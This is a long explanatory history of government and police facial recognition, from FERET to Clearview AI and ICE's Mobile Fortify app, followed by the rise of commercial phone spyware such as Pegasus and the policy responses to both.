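Civilian researchers worked on the problem too. *Man-Machine Interaction in Human-Face Identification* (Goldstein, Harmon and Lesk, 1972) reports work at Bell Labs, the telephone system's research arm, in which a person described a face while a computer narrowed down a file of 255 people. In 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland of MIT introduced a method that needed no operator. It calculated an average face from a set of photographs and described each new face by how it differed from the average. They had developed it with Arbitron, a ratings company that wanted to know which members of a household were watching television.

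### The Defense Department's FERET program

In 1993 the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office started the Face Recognition Technology program, or FERET. It chose five research teams, including Pentland's, from 24 proposals. According to *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, an account from NIST, the federal measurement agency, the program ran until 1998 and cost more than $6.5 million.

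Before FERET, researchers often reported that their software was right more than 95 percent of the time, but they usually tested it on their own photographs of fewer than 50 people, so nobody could tell whose software was better. FERET collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people, some of whom sat for photographs more than two years apart. It gave developers part of the collection and kept the rest hidden for tests, so that they could not tune their software to the test images. In the last round, in September 1996, each program had to compare 3,323 images with 3,816 others.

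Police were among the intended users from the beginning. Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996), in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*, describe an "electronic mug book" that would show the 20 faces most like the one in a surveillance photo and leave the final decision to a trained agent. They also expected the technology to be used to watch airports for terrorists and catch people applying for several driver's licenses. The software's later spread to police was therefore consistent with its intended use, but police often searched photographs collected for other purposes, which was a form of function creep.

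### How government tests helped sell the products

By 2000 dozens of facial recognition systems were on the market. *Evaluation Report* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001) calls this the biggest change since FERET and says that many commercial systems still used concepts from FERET. Lau Technologies, for example, had licensed MIT's method. Government agencies kept asking which product to buy, so the counterdrug office and two other federal sponsors organized a public test in May and June 2000.

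Five companies took part, but only three finished comparing the 13,872 images within the 72 hours allowed. One company that withdrew said the test was "too unconstrained for our currently released product." The sponsors published prices along with the results and planned to weigh the findings heavily in their own purchases. They also warned that the report was not a buyer's guide, because a system that did well on one kind of image could do badly on another.

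The Patriot Act required the next test, held in 2002, as part of a plan to use biometrics at the border, according to Route Fifty's *NIST rates facial recognition systems* (2003). Ten companies' products processed 121,589 images of 37,437 people. The images came from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications, American City & County's *Face Recognition Gets Lift, U.S. Says* reports. The best systems confirmed a person's identity 90 percent of the time when allowed to wrongly accept one impostor in 100, and about 80 percent of the time when allowed one in 1,000. NIST found that results were about half as good for outdoor images as for indoor ones, and that the systems recognized men more easily than women and older people more easily than younger ones.

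The Defense Department did more for facial recognition than for crime prediction. FERET gave developers data they could not easily have collected themselves, and the public tests gave buyers a reason to trust the products. The technology would probably have reached the market without this help, because Pentland's method already existed and had a commercial sponsor.

### How a one-to-many search works

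A one-to-many face search compares an image with a whole database, whereas a passport gate compares a traveler's face only with the photo in the passport. The search software finds the face, adjusts for its size and angle, and converts it into a template, which is a list of numbers that should be similar for any two photos of the same person. Bledsoe's 20 distances were a simple template. The software then compares the new template with every stored one and gives each pair a similarity score.

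An operator can set a threshold and look only at pairs that score above it. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also excludes some true ones. Many police systems instead show a candidate list of the 20 or 50 highest-scoring photos. The list can be full even if the person in the photo isn't in the database.

The false match rate, *f*, is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. With *N* photographs of other people in the database:

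**Expected false matches = N × f**

Suppose police search 10 million driver's license photos for a man filmed robbing a shop.

| False match rate | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Even a false match rate of one in 100,000 would give detectives about 100 wrong people and at most one right one. If the robber has no license in that state, all the matches are wrong. Ranking the matches helps, because the right person often comes first when the photo is good. But images from shop cameras are often poor, and the wrong people near the top of the list will look like the robber, which makes it easier for a detective or a witness to choose one of them.

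### Tampa and Boston

Scanning a crowd multiplies the comparisons again. On January 28, 2001, security officials at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, scanned fans' faces and compared them with a database of wanted people. Route Fifty's *We can see clearly now* reports that the system produced more than a dozen possible matches, all of them false. If 70,000 fans pass a camera and the watch list has 1,000 names, the software makes 70 million comparisons. Even a false match rate of one in a million would produce 70 false alarms.

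Tampa's police tried again that summer with cameras in a nightlife district. The ACLU obtained their logs and found that the system had not correctly identified anyone on its list, and the police later abandoned it. Boston's Logan airport, where two of the planes hijacked on September 11 had taken off, tested facial recognition in 2002 and declined to install it because the technology was right only slightly more than half the time.

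These projects ended because they did not work, so no court or legislature had to stop them, which left little in place to restrain the technology once it improved. In the next federal test, in 2006, the best software failed to recognize the right person only 1 percent of the time, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. But one of the investigators warned, according to Route Fifty, that the test had used cooperative subjects and that catching terrorists at a border was "a very different thing."

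### Pinellas County

Police had more success with still photographs. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, across the bay from Tampa, started a face search system around 2001 with federal money. It began with booking photos and later added the state's driver's license photos. Deputies could search from their patrol cars, and more than 200 other agencies eventually got access. Those agencies needed only a login, so their local councils had no purchase to vote on.

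By 2016 officers were running about 8,000 facial recognition searches a month, and the sheriff did not require reasonable suspicion for a search. The county's public defender said the sheriff's office had never told the defense that it had used the technology in a case.

In 2015 undercover detectives in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine and photographed the seller with a phone. An analyst searched the Pinellas system, which listed Willie Allen Lynch as a possible match. The software gave the match one star, and the analyst testified that she did not know the maximum number of stars. Lynch's defense was that the police had the wrong man, but he never saw the other possible matches. In 2018 a Florida appeals court upheld his conviction because he could not show that the other photos would have helped him, which he could hardly have done without seeing them.

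### Iraq, Afghanistan and the Janus program

American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used portable devices to record fingerprints, irises and faces. In 2011 the *New York Times* reported that military and local databases covered about 2.2 million Iraqis and 1.5 million Afghans. That year the records helped recapture about 35 of the hundreds of prisoners who had tunneled out of a jail in Kandahar. Faces were the least reliable of the three measurements, so this example is better evidence for biometrics in general than for face search.

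Pinellas County had its facial recognition system before the United States invaded Iraq, so the dates do not support a general account in which the technology moved from overseas wars to local police. The same newspaper described it that way in 2015, with San Diego as its main example. The wars did give investigators at home more data to search, since the FBI gained access to the Defense Department's photographs.

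Intelligence agencies returned to facial recognition research in 2014, when their joint research office, IARPA, started a program called Janus. It aimed to recognize faces in ordinary photos and video despite bad lighting and odd angles, a problem Bledsoe had been unable to solve fifty years earlier. Like FERET, it funded research teams and released a shared set of test images. The first set covered 500 people.

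Companies had far more data by then. In 2014 Facebook announced a system trained on 4.4 million photos of about 4,000 users, which came close to human accuracy on a standard test. Such systems used neural networks, which learn from examples what to measure. In federal tests, the share of searches that failed to find the right person fell from 4 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. Janus probably contributed to that improvement but was not the main source of the method or the data.

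FBI and Defense Department officials worked closely with the Janus researchers, according to records that the ACLU obtained through a lawsuit and the *Washington Post* described in 2023. The work led to a search tool called Horus, which went to a Pentagon office that helps supply technology to police. It is unclear how many police departments used it.

### The FBI searches driver's licenses

Driver's license agencies first adopted facial recognition to catch fraud. Nineteen states were using it on license applications by about 2007, and Illinois caught around five fraudulent applications per business day. The photos were also well suited to police searches, because license offices photograph nearly every adult from the front in good light.

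From 2011, an FBI agent could send a picture to a special unit, which searched the bureau's own collection and asked state license agencies to search theirs, so the FBI did not have to buy or copy the license photos. An FBI examiner reviewed the possible matches and sent the agent the best one or two as leads. By the end of 2015, the unit had requested more than 36,000 searches of license photos in 16 states. This was function creep, since drivers had posed for the photos to get a license.

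### Why no law stopped the spread

American surveillance law mostly covers entering places, intercepting communications and, since *Carpenter*, tracking people's movements. Searching stored photos for a face involves none of these. The Supreme Court also wrote in 1973 that nobody can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world." That case was about voice samples, and recognizing a face in the street is very different from comparing it with millions of photographs. But no court had ruled that police needed a warrant for a face search.

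Congress restricted the release of license records in 1994 but exempted law enforcement. Illinois passed a strict law on biometric data in 2008 that covered private companies but not the police. Vermont banned its license agency from using biometrics in 2004, but nobody was checking whether the agency complied, and it ran a face search program from 2012 until the ACLU exposed it in 2017.

*The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 study by Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, gave the first broad picture of police use of facial recognition. The center sent records requests to more than 100 police agencies and found that 52 had used the technology. It estimated that police could search photos of 117 million American adults, about half the total. That figure includes people the police had never investigated. The study called this a lineup because every search of a license database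 compares the suspect with all the drivers in it.

No state had a comprehensive law on police face searches. Only nine of the 52 agencies said they checked their officers' searches for misuse, and only one had a policy that expressly barred officers from using the technology to track political or religious activity. Only San Diego's regional agency had rules approved by elected officials. A 2012 study with an FBI co-author had tested commercial software on Pinellas booking photos and found it less accurate on Black people, women and young adults. Even so, very few agencies had made accuracy tests a condition of buying a system.

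The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported similar gaps at the FBI in May 2016. The bureau's face unit could search about 411 million photos, and the FBI had run searches for years before it published up-to-date privacy assessments. In the FBI's tests, a list of 50 candidates included the right person 86 percent of the time. The bureau had not tested the shorter lists that officers could request, measured how often the system produced false matches, or checked the accuracy of the state systems it relied on.

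The Justice Department replied that the results were only leads, which trained examiners reviewed before anyone acted on them. Such leads can be valuable. In 2018, when their fingerprint system was slow to respond, police in Maryland used a face search to identify the man who had just killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper. But the department's reply does not resolve the GAO's criticism, because investigators can question or watch an innocent person based on a lead, and the FBI did not know how often its searches pointed to innocent people.

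In June 2019 the GAO told Congress that the FBI's facial recognition unit now had access to 641 million photos. The Justice Department and the FBI had fully carried out one of the GAO's six recommendations.

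## Facial recognition meets bans and expands again, 2019–2026

In May 2019, a few weeks before the GAO described the FBI's 641 million photos, San Francisco became the first American city to bar its police from using facial recognition. Other cities followed over the next two years, and three large technology companies stopped selling the software to American police. But a start-up was already giving officers a tool to search for faces in pictures collected from the web. By 2026, immigration agents were using their phones to scan people's faces on the street.

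### Clearview AI goes straight to the officers

Clearview AI, a New York company, built its database by copying pictures from social media and other public websites instead of using government photos. According to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (7th Cir. 2026), a search returns other photos of the same person with links to the pages they came from. Those pages can reveal the person's name, and sometimes their friends, religion or politics. The National Law Review puts the database at more than 60 billion images, nearly a hundred times as many as the FBI's unit could search in 2019.

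Clearview offered free trials to individual officers, who could start searching without a contract, a council vote or their chief's knowledge. Unlike a federal grant, a free trial required no application that someone could later ask to see. Using leaked company data, BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that people at 1,803 publicly funded agencies had used or tried the software by February 2020.

A *New York Times* article exposed the company in January 2020 and showed why officers liked the product. A bystander in Indiana had filmed a man shooting another man in a park. With it, state police identified the gunman within 20 minutes, because he appeared in a captioned video on social media. He had no driver's license or adult arrest record, so a search of government photos would have missed him.

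Clearview began as a commercial product. Its early customers included private companies such as the department store Macy's, and ICE signed a contract with Clearview in September 2025.

### Illinois closes the private market

Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, the strictest in the country, requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face templates, and lets those people sue. The ACLU sued Clearview under the law, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed never to give private parties access to its database unless it complied with the law. Clearview also agreed to stop giving police officers trial access without their employers' approval, and not to serve Illinois police for five years. Because the law does not cover police, Clearview lost its private customers but kept its police business. According to the Seventh Circuit, its customers are now government agencies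 and their contractors.

A settlement in a separate class action would have paid people in Clearview's database a combined 23 percent of the company's value if it went public or changed hands. Wainer's *Take It at Face Value* points out that Clearview's success depends on the harm the plaintiffs were suing over. The Seventh Circuit threw out the deal in July 2026 on different grounds. The settlement gave Illinois residents ten shares each and people in most other states one, and nobody had represented the second group when the lawyers divided the money. The judges did not object that the deal would let Clearview keep collecting photos.

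Potential damages for breaking the Illinois law have also fallen, though its requirements still apply in full. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that people suing in the region's federal courts can now recover damages once per person instead of once per scan.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police ran a dim frame from the security video through their face search system, which returned 243 candidates, according to the *New York Times*. An old license photo of Robert Williams came ninth, and an analyst judged it the best match. A detective put the photo in a lineup for a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. Her choice added very little evidence, because she was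 comparing him with the same video the software had used. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and follow rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone because of a face search alone, or because of a lineup that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the lineup. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's errors and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant.

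Detroit's policy already called a match only an investigative lead when its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023 for a carjacking she had not committed. The settlement turned that principle into a test that a judge could apply, but it binds only Detroit. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face match without other evidence connecting them to the crime.

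### City bans and sales pauses

Most of the city bans are still in effect, but they apply only to each city's own staff. The *Post* found in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them since the ban, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received results from a neighboring department at least 13 times.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. A private nonprofit there ran live facial recognition on its own cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones, until the police paused the alerts in 2025. Virginia's legislature stopped local police from using the technology in 2021 and let them resume, with accuracy requirements, a year later.

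Minneapolis banned police use of facial recognition in 2021, but the ban did not apply to federal agents. In early 2026 thousands of them arrived in the area for an immigration operation in which face scanning played "an integral role," according to the opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026).

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on their facial recognition businesses in one week of June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM said it would stop offering general facial recognition software. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until Congress regulated the technology, which it has not done. But these companies were not the main police suppliers, and NEC, Idemia and Clearview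 kept selling. In 2023 IBM took a British government contract for a biometric system that was to include face matching.

### Live cameras in Britain and the European Union

South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, while he was shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and again at a protest the next year. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The force's rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watch list and where to place the cameras, and it had failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court considered the intrusion on Bridges proportionate and did not forbid live scanning, which police continued to use after writing tighter policies.

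Britain has since expanded police facial recognition faster than it has legislated for it. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated law. The next month, before the consultation closed, it announced that the number of live facial recognition vans would rise from 10 to 50.

The EU's AI Act is stricter. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent attack and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use an exception, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use, in advance unless the case is urgent. The Act also bans companies from building a database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did.

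Searches of recorded images fall under looser rules than live searches. In 2025 Hungary let its police use face searches for petty offenses, including attending a banned Pride march. Which rules apply to a search depends largely on how soon after recording police can run it without it counting as "live."

### What the searches solve and how often they err

London's Metropolitan Police have published some of the best figures in favor of live facial recognition. In the year to September 2025, their cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests. The force counted ten false alerts. Eight involved Black people, which is too few cases to measure bias but enough to justify looking for it. Officers might also have found some of the people they arrested without the cameras.

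Results depend heavily on the threshold for reporting a match. In government-commissioned tests of Britain's national police photo database, published in December 2025, the software at one setting wrongly produced a match in 5.5 percent of searches for Black people and 0.04 percent for white people. Police leaders had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but they reversed the change after the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent and forces complained. The Home Office has since bought different software, which it says showed no significant bias in testing.

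American evidence on whether facial recognition reduces crime is more limited. A 2024 study of 268 cities by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that violent crime fell more where police had adopted the technology. The cities chose when to adopt it, though, so other changes in policing could explain part of the difference.

### Mobile Fortify: from the airport to the street

Congress told Homeland Security to record foreigners entering and leaving the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) built the Traveler Verification Service to check their faces. CBP limited how long it kept the photos and let US citizens opt out, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. Mobile Fortify, a phone app that CBP developed, lets agents on the street use the same service.

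Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarizes a February 2025 privacy form that describes how agents use the app. An agent photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to the traveler service. If there is no match, the agent can take fingerprints with the phone's camera and search the department's main biometric database. That month, the department withdrew a 2023 directive that had required bias testing and oversight of facial recognition.

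ICE started using the app on May 20, 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). CBP runs the matching software, which NEC supplies, and ICE's phones only display the results. ICE therefore got facial recognition without buying a system, and it did not test the one it was using. The inventory classed the app as "high-impact" and deployed, but listed testing, the impact assessment and an appeal process as in progress.

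User manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* say an agent can see a person's name, birth date and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person deported. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) gives a much larger number of images, probably because it counts everything in the underlying databases, not just the photos the app compares.

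404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that people cannot decline a scan and that the government keeps their photos for 15 years, whatever their citizenship. Agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026. In Chicago, they handcuffed a US citizen who was walking home from a gym without identification, put him in a car and photographed his face. The man later told reporters that one of the agents then said, "He does got papers." The scan may have shortened his detention, but he had given the agents no evident reason to detain him. In June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that the department had also used facial recognition on protesters, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

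ICE has called the results of its facial recognition app a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. But in the best-documented error, two scans of one detained woman returned two different names, both wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony described in 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Such mistakes are predictable, since even a false match rate of one in 10 million would produce about 20 false matches in a search of 200 million photos.

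Illinois and Chicago sued over the app and other immigration enforcement tactics on January 12, 2026. They argue that federal law allows agents to collect biometrics inside the country only after deportation proceedings begin. The government planned to ask the court to dismiss the case, partly for lack of jurisdiction, and the case was still pending in March (Mustafa, 2026, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*).

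### Local police get their own version

Two related apps are meant for local police with 287(g) agreements, which let them enforce federal immigration law. 404 Media reported on the first, CBP's Mobile Identify, in November 2025. After an officer scans a face, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed the second, the ICE Task Force Module, in June 2026. It isn't clear how much software the apps share.

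| | Mobile Fortify | Task Force Module |
|---|---|---|
| Users | ICE and CBP agents | Local officers working under ICE's authority |
| Start date | May 20, 2025, at ICE | September 24, 2025, on its privacy form |
| Face search | CBP's traveler service; manuals cite 200 million images | More than 250 million visa and Homeland Security records |
| What the officer sees | Identity and immigration details | An instruction not to detain, or a code for getting more information from ICE |
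| Photos kept | 15 years | 15 years |

According to the module's privacy form, described in Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, officers will not know a person's citizenship before scanning, and people get no notice. The app also records where each scan took place. Local officers see less than federal agents do, which limits casual snooping, but the federal government receives the same kind of photo.

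Most of the likely users belong to agencies in the Task Force Model, the type of 287(g) agreement under which officers enforce immigration law during ordinary patrols. The Obama administration dropped this model in 2012, and the Trump administration revived it in 2025. The count on ICE's website rose from 522 agencies on September 25, 2025, to 1,300 on June 17, 2026, and 2,067 on December 1, according to Ramm's *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies in 14 Months* (2026). A separate copy of the page, ICE's *Delegation of Immigration Authority Section 287(g) INA* (2026), shows 1,273 on June 15, which is consistent with Ramm's figures.

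Money and state law explain much of the growth. ICE pays the salary and benefits of each eligible trained officer, plus up to a quarter of overtime, according to Axios' *Trump bets on local cops for help with ICE raids* (2025). These payments work like the grants that paid for cameras after 2001, but Texas also requires sheriffs whose counties run a jail to sign some form of 287(g) agreement by December 1, 2026.

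The count of 2,067 agencies doesn't show how many officers have the app, and ICE does not publish that number. ILRC's *Annotated 287(g) Task Force Model Agreement* (2026) explains that only officers whom ICE has trained and named can enforce immigration law, and that an agency may have just one. The training is a 40-hour online course. In March 2025, when 141 agencies had joined, ICE counted 625 trained participants. Ramm found no report of a local officer scanning anyone with the app, though the start date on the form suggests that some could have done so since September 2025.

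### Chinese demand and Chinese exports

In China, local governments helped build the facial recognition industry by buying its products. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched almost three million government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest drawn from news reports. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an incident. To test whether the technology worked, the economists looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

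Companies that won these contracts then developed more software, including products for private customers. An earlier paper by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman points to data as one reason. Firms working for police in areas with many cameras later produced more commercial software than firms whose police clients had few. Government demand helped create products for the wider market, as it had in the United States with FERET, but on a far larger scale.

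The news reports probably miss many protests, and a government that buys cameras may also tighten control in ways the purchasing records do not show. The weather test helps more with the first problem than with the second.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists examined 1,636 AI export deals between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 201 deals involving facial recognition, and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. The economists found no such pattern in AI bought from the United States or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. However, they counted deals regardless of size, and their data do not show how buyers used the equipment. A government that fears protests might have become more repressive even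 without it.

The United States put several leading Chinese suppliers, including Hikvision and SenseTime, on an export blacklist in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. American firms now need a license to sell them parts and software. The blacklist does not stop the companies from selling their own cameras and software to other governments.

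## Phone spyware becomes a commercial product, 2003–2026

Companies in Italy, Germany and Israel have sold governments software that breaks into phones, which is more intrusive than the cameras Hikvision exports for watching public places. The operator of this commercial spyware can turn on the phone's microphone and camera, and can read encrypted messages because the phone decrypts them for its owner. In the early 2000s, mainly the NSA and a few similar agencies did this kind of hacking. In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that some 100 countries had access to spyware and other intrusion tools, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

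### Trained staff and undisclosed flaws

Hacking Team began in Milan in 2003 as a small computer security business, and the city's police were an early customer. The Israeli companies had closer ties to intelligence agencies. NSO Group, founded in 2010, hired many veterans of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, had commanded a technology unit in Israeli military intelligence, and a former commander of Unit 8200 helped found Paragon Solutions.

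Some former NSA employees also took their skills abroad. Reuters reported in 2019 that more than a dozen American intelligence veterans had helped the United Arab Emirates spy on dissidents and journalists. In 2021 three of the veterans agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges that included working without the license American law requires for such services.

The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts Investigating the Role of Intermediaries* (2026) lists limited in-house capacity among the reasons that states turn to the open market.

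Vendors also need flaws in phones and apps that the makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. People who find such flaws can report or sell them. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had budgeted $25 million that year to buy them. Zerodium, a broker, publicly offered $1 million for a way into iPhones in 2015 and up to $2.5 million for a way into Android phones in 2019. Hacking Team paid a Russian freelancer $45,000 for one flaw.

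Intelligence agencies helped create this market, but they can't control who else buys from it. In October 2025 Peter Williams, who had worked in Australian signals intelligence, pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools from his employer and selling them to a Russian broker. His employer was a division of L3Harris, which once sold StingRays to American police.

### Buyers and targets

| Seller | Main base | Product | Known buyers or targets | Later history |
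|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | Italy | Remote Control System | Sold to Sudan, Ethiopia and the FBI | Hacked in 2015; new owner and name in 2019 |
| FinFisher | Germany | FinSpy | Activists from Bahrain | Insolvent in 2022 |
| NSO Group | Israel | Pegasus | Journalists, activists and politicians in many countries | On the US blacklist since 2021 |
| Intellexa | Greece | Predator | A Greek journalist and an opposition leader | US sanctions in 2024, lifted for three people in 2025 |
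| Paragon | Israel | Graphite | Italian journalists and activists | American owners since 2024 |

The best evidence on Hacking Team's customers came from a hacker, who published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files in July 2015. The files included an invoice to Sudan, where the company had denied doing business.

For the other sellers, most of the evidence comes from victims' phones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International check phones for traces of particular spyware. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with links that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab, which traced the links to Pegasus. Two years later the group scanned the internet and found suspected Pegasus infections in 45 countries. A scan is weaker evidence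 than an examination of a phone, because the phone may appear to be in a country that its traffic only passes through.

Researchers usually have to infer who the spyware customer is from who was targeted. They also mostly examine the phones of people who already suspect something is wrong, so their cases prove that governments abuse spyware but not how often they do.

In July 2021 seventeen news organizations published the Pegasus Project, which the French nonprofit Forbidden Stories coordinated. It relied on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which the reporters believed belonged to people of interest selected by NSO's customers. They identified more than 1,000 of the owners, including about 180 journalists. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found signs of a successful Pegasus infection on 23 and an attempted one on 14. NSO denied that the phone numbers were a list of its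 customers' targets.

The list is good evidence of whom governments were interested in, but not of how many people they hacked. Amnesty would probably not have found so many affected phones if the list were unconnected with NSO's customers. On some of them, the first traces appeared within seconds of the time recorded beside the number. The 30 phones without traces are weak evidence against this connection, since some owners had replaced their phones and Android phones keep fewer records. But a number on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone or tried to. The 67 phones were also not a random sample, so it would be wrong to apply their 55 percent rate to the whole list and conclude that Pegasus had targeted 27,000 people.

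### NSA tools spread by theft

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The following April it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, apparently after a warning from the agency, but many organizations had not installed it.

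On May 12, 2017, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and displayed a ransom demand. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals canceled around 19,000 appointments, and the British government later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide losses run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

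That June, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk, and the White House put the total damage at $10 billion. Both worldwide figures depend on rough guesses about lost business. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so the NSA's tools caused only part of the harm.

Using a tool can also let others copy it. The security company Symantec found that hackers linked to China were using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the hackers might have copied them from an NSA attack.

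These events sharpened a debate over when agencies should tell manufacturers about flaws. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and wanted governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. Defenders of secrecy reply that the United States would lose intelligence while its rivals kept their own stockpiles. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 flaws partly supports them, estimating that outsiders discover only 5.7 percent of a stockpile within a year. But that figure excludes theft, which is how EternalBlue leaked, and AI that finds software flaws has probably raised the rate since.

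In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which security flaws to disclose. Officials from several agencies weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the risk to the public. But agreements with outside partners can restrict disclosure, so the government may be unable to report a flaw exploited by a tool it has bought.

### An alternative to weakening encryption

Police wiretaps often run into encryption that investigators cannot break. Governments could require companies to build in a way to read everyone's messages, but intruders might find it too, as they did in phone networks built to allow wiretaps. Vendors and police present spyware as a narrower alternative because it targets individual phones. It is also expensive. Between 2018 and 2020, the spyware vendor NSO charged European governments a standard price of about $7 million for the ability to hack 15 phones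 at once.

Some critics of government access to encrypted data have accepted a version of this argument. In 2014 the computer security experts Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued that letting police with a warrant hack through existing flaws would be safer than built-in access. According to an article in Lawfare, spyware is not inherently bad, and American investment could give Washington more control over the industry.

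This is a good argument against banning spyware outright, but the products work only while the flaws remain unfixed, which leaves everyone else's phones exposed. Bellovin and his colleagues wanted police to report flaws to manufacturers even while exploiting them, but a company that sells access to many governments has a strong incentive not to report them.

### Export licenses

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and related technology. Its members added intrusion software to their control lists in December 2013, but each government still decides which sales to allow. Italy let Hacking Team export under a general license until April 2016, nine months after a leak exposed the company's customers. In the United States, security researchers objected that a 2015 draft rule could require them to get a license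 before telling a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The members narrowed the wording of the controls in 2017, and the American rule took effect in 2022.

The clearest result came in Germany, where prosecutors investigated FinFisher for supplying spyware to Turkey without a license and moved to seize its money. The company became insolvent, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers.

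Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it follows the group's control lists, and its defense ministry must approve NSO's exports. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Israel had used these approvals to win diplomatic favors and refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus for fear of angering Russia. Licensing therefore stopped some sales, but mainly to protect Israel's foreign relations. In November 2021, after the Pegasus Project, the ministry reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for cyber exports from 102 to 37.

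### The American blacklist and Executive Order 14093

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on the trade blacklist that already included Hikvision. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) notes that the department will by default refuse licenses to supply them. NSO cut about 100 jobs in 2022. L3Harris considered buying NSO's technology that year but dropped the idea after the White House objected. The blacklist hurt NSO's finances and its prospects in the United States, but other governments could still buy Pegasus.

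By March 2023, officials had found that at least 50 American government employees abroad were confirmed or probable targets of spyware. That month, President Biden issued Executive Order 14093, which bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. The order leaves much of that judgment to the agency that wants the tool, and it does not cover state or local police.

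Britain and France launched an international effort, the Pall Mall Process, in February 2024. The next year more than 20 governments endorsed a code of practice on the oversight and purchase of commercial spyware. The code is voluntary, and Israel did not endorse it.

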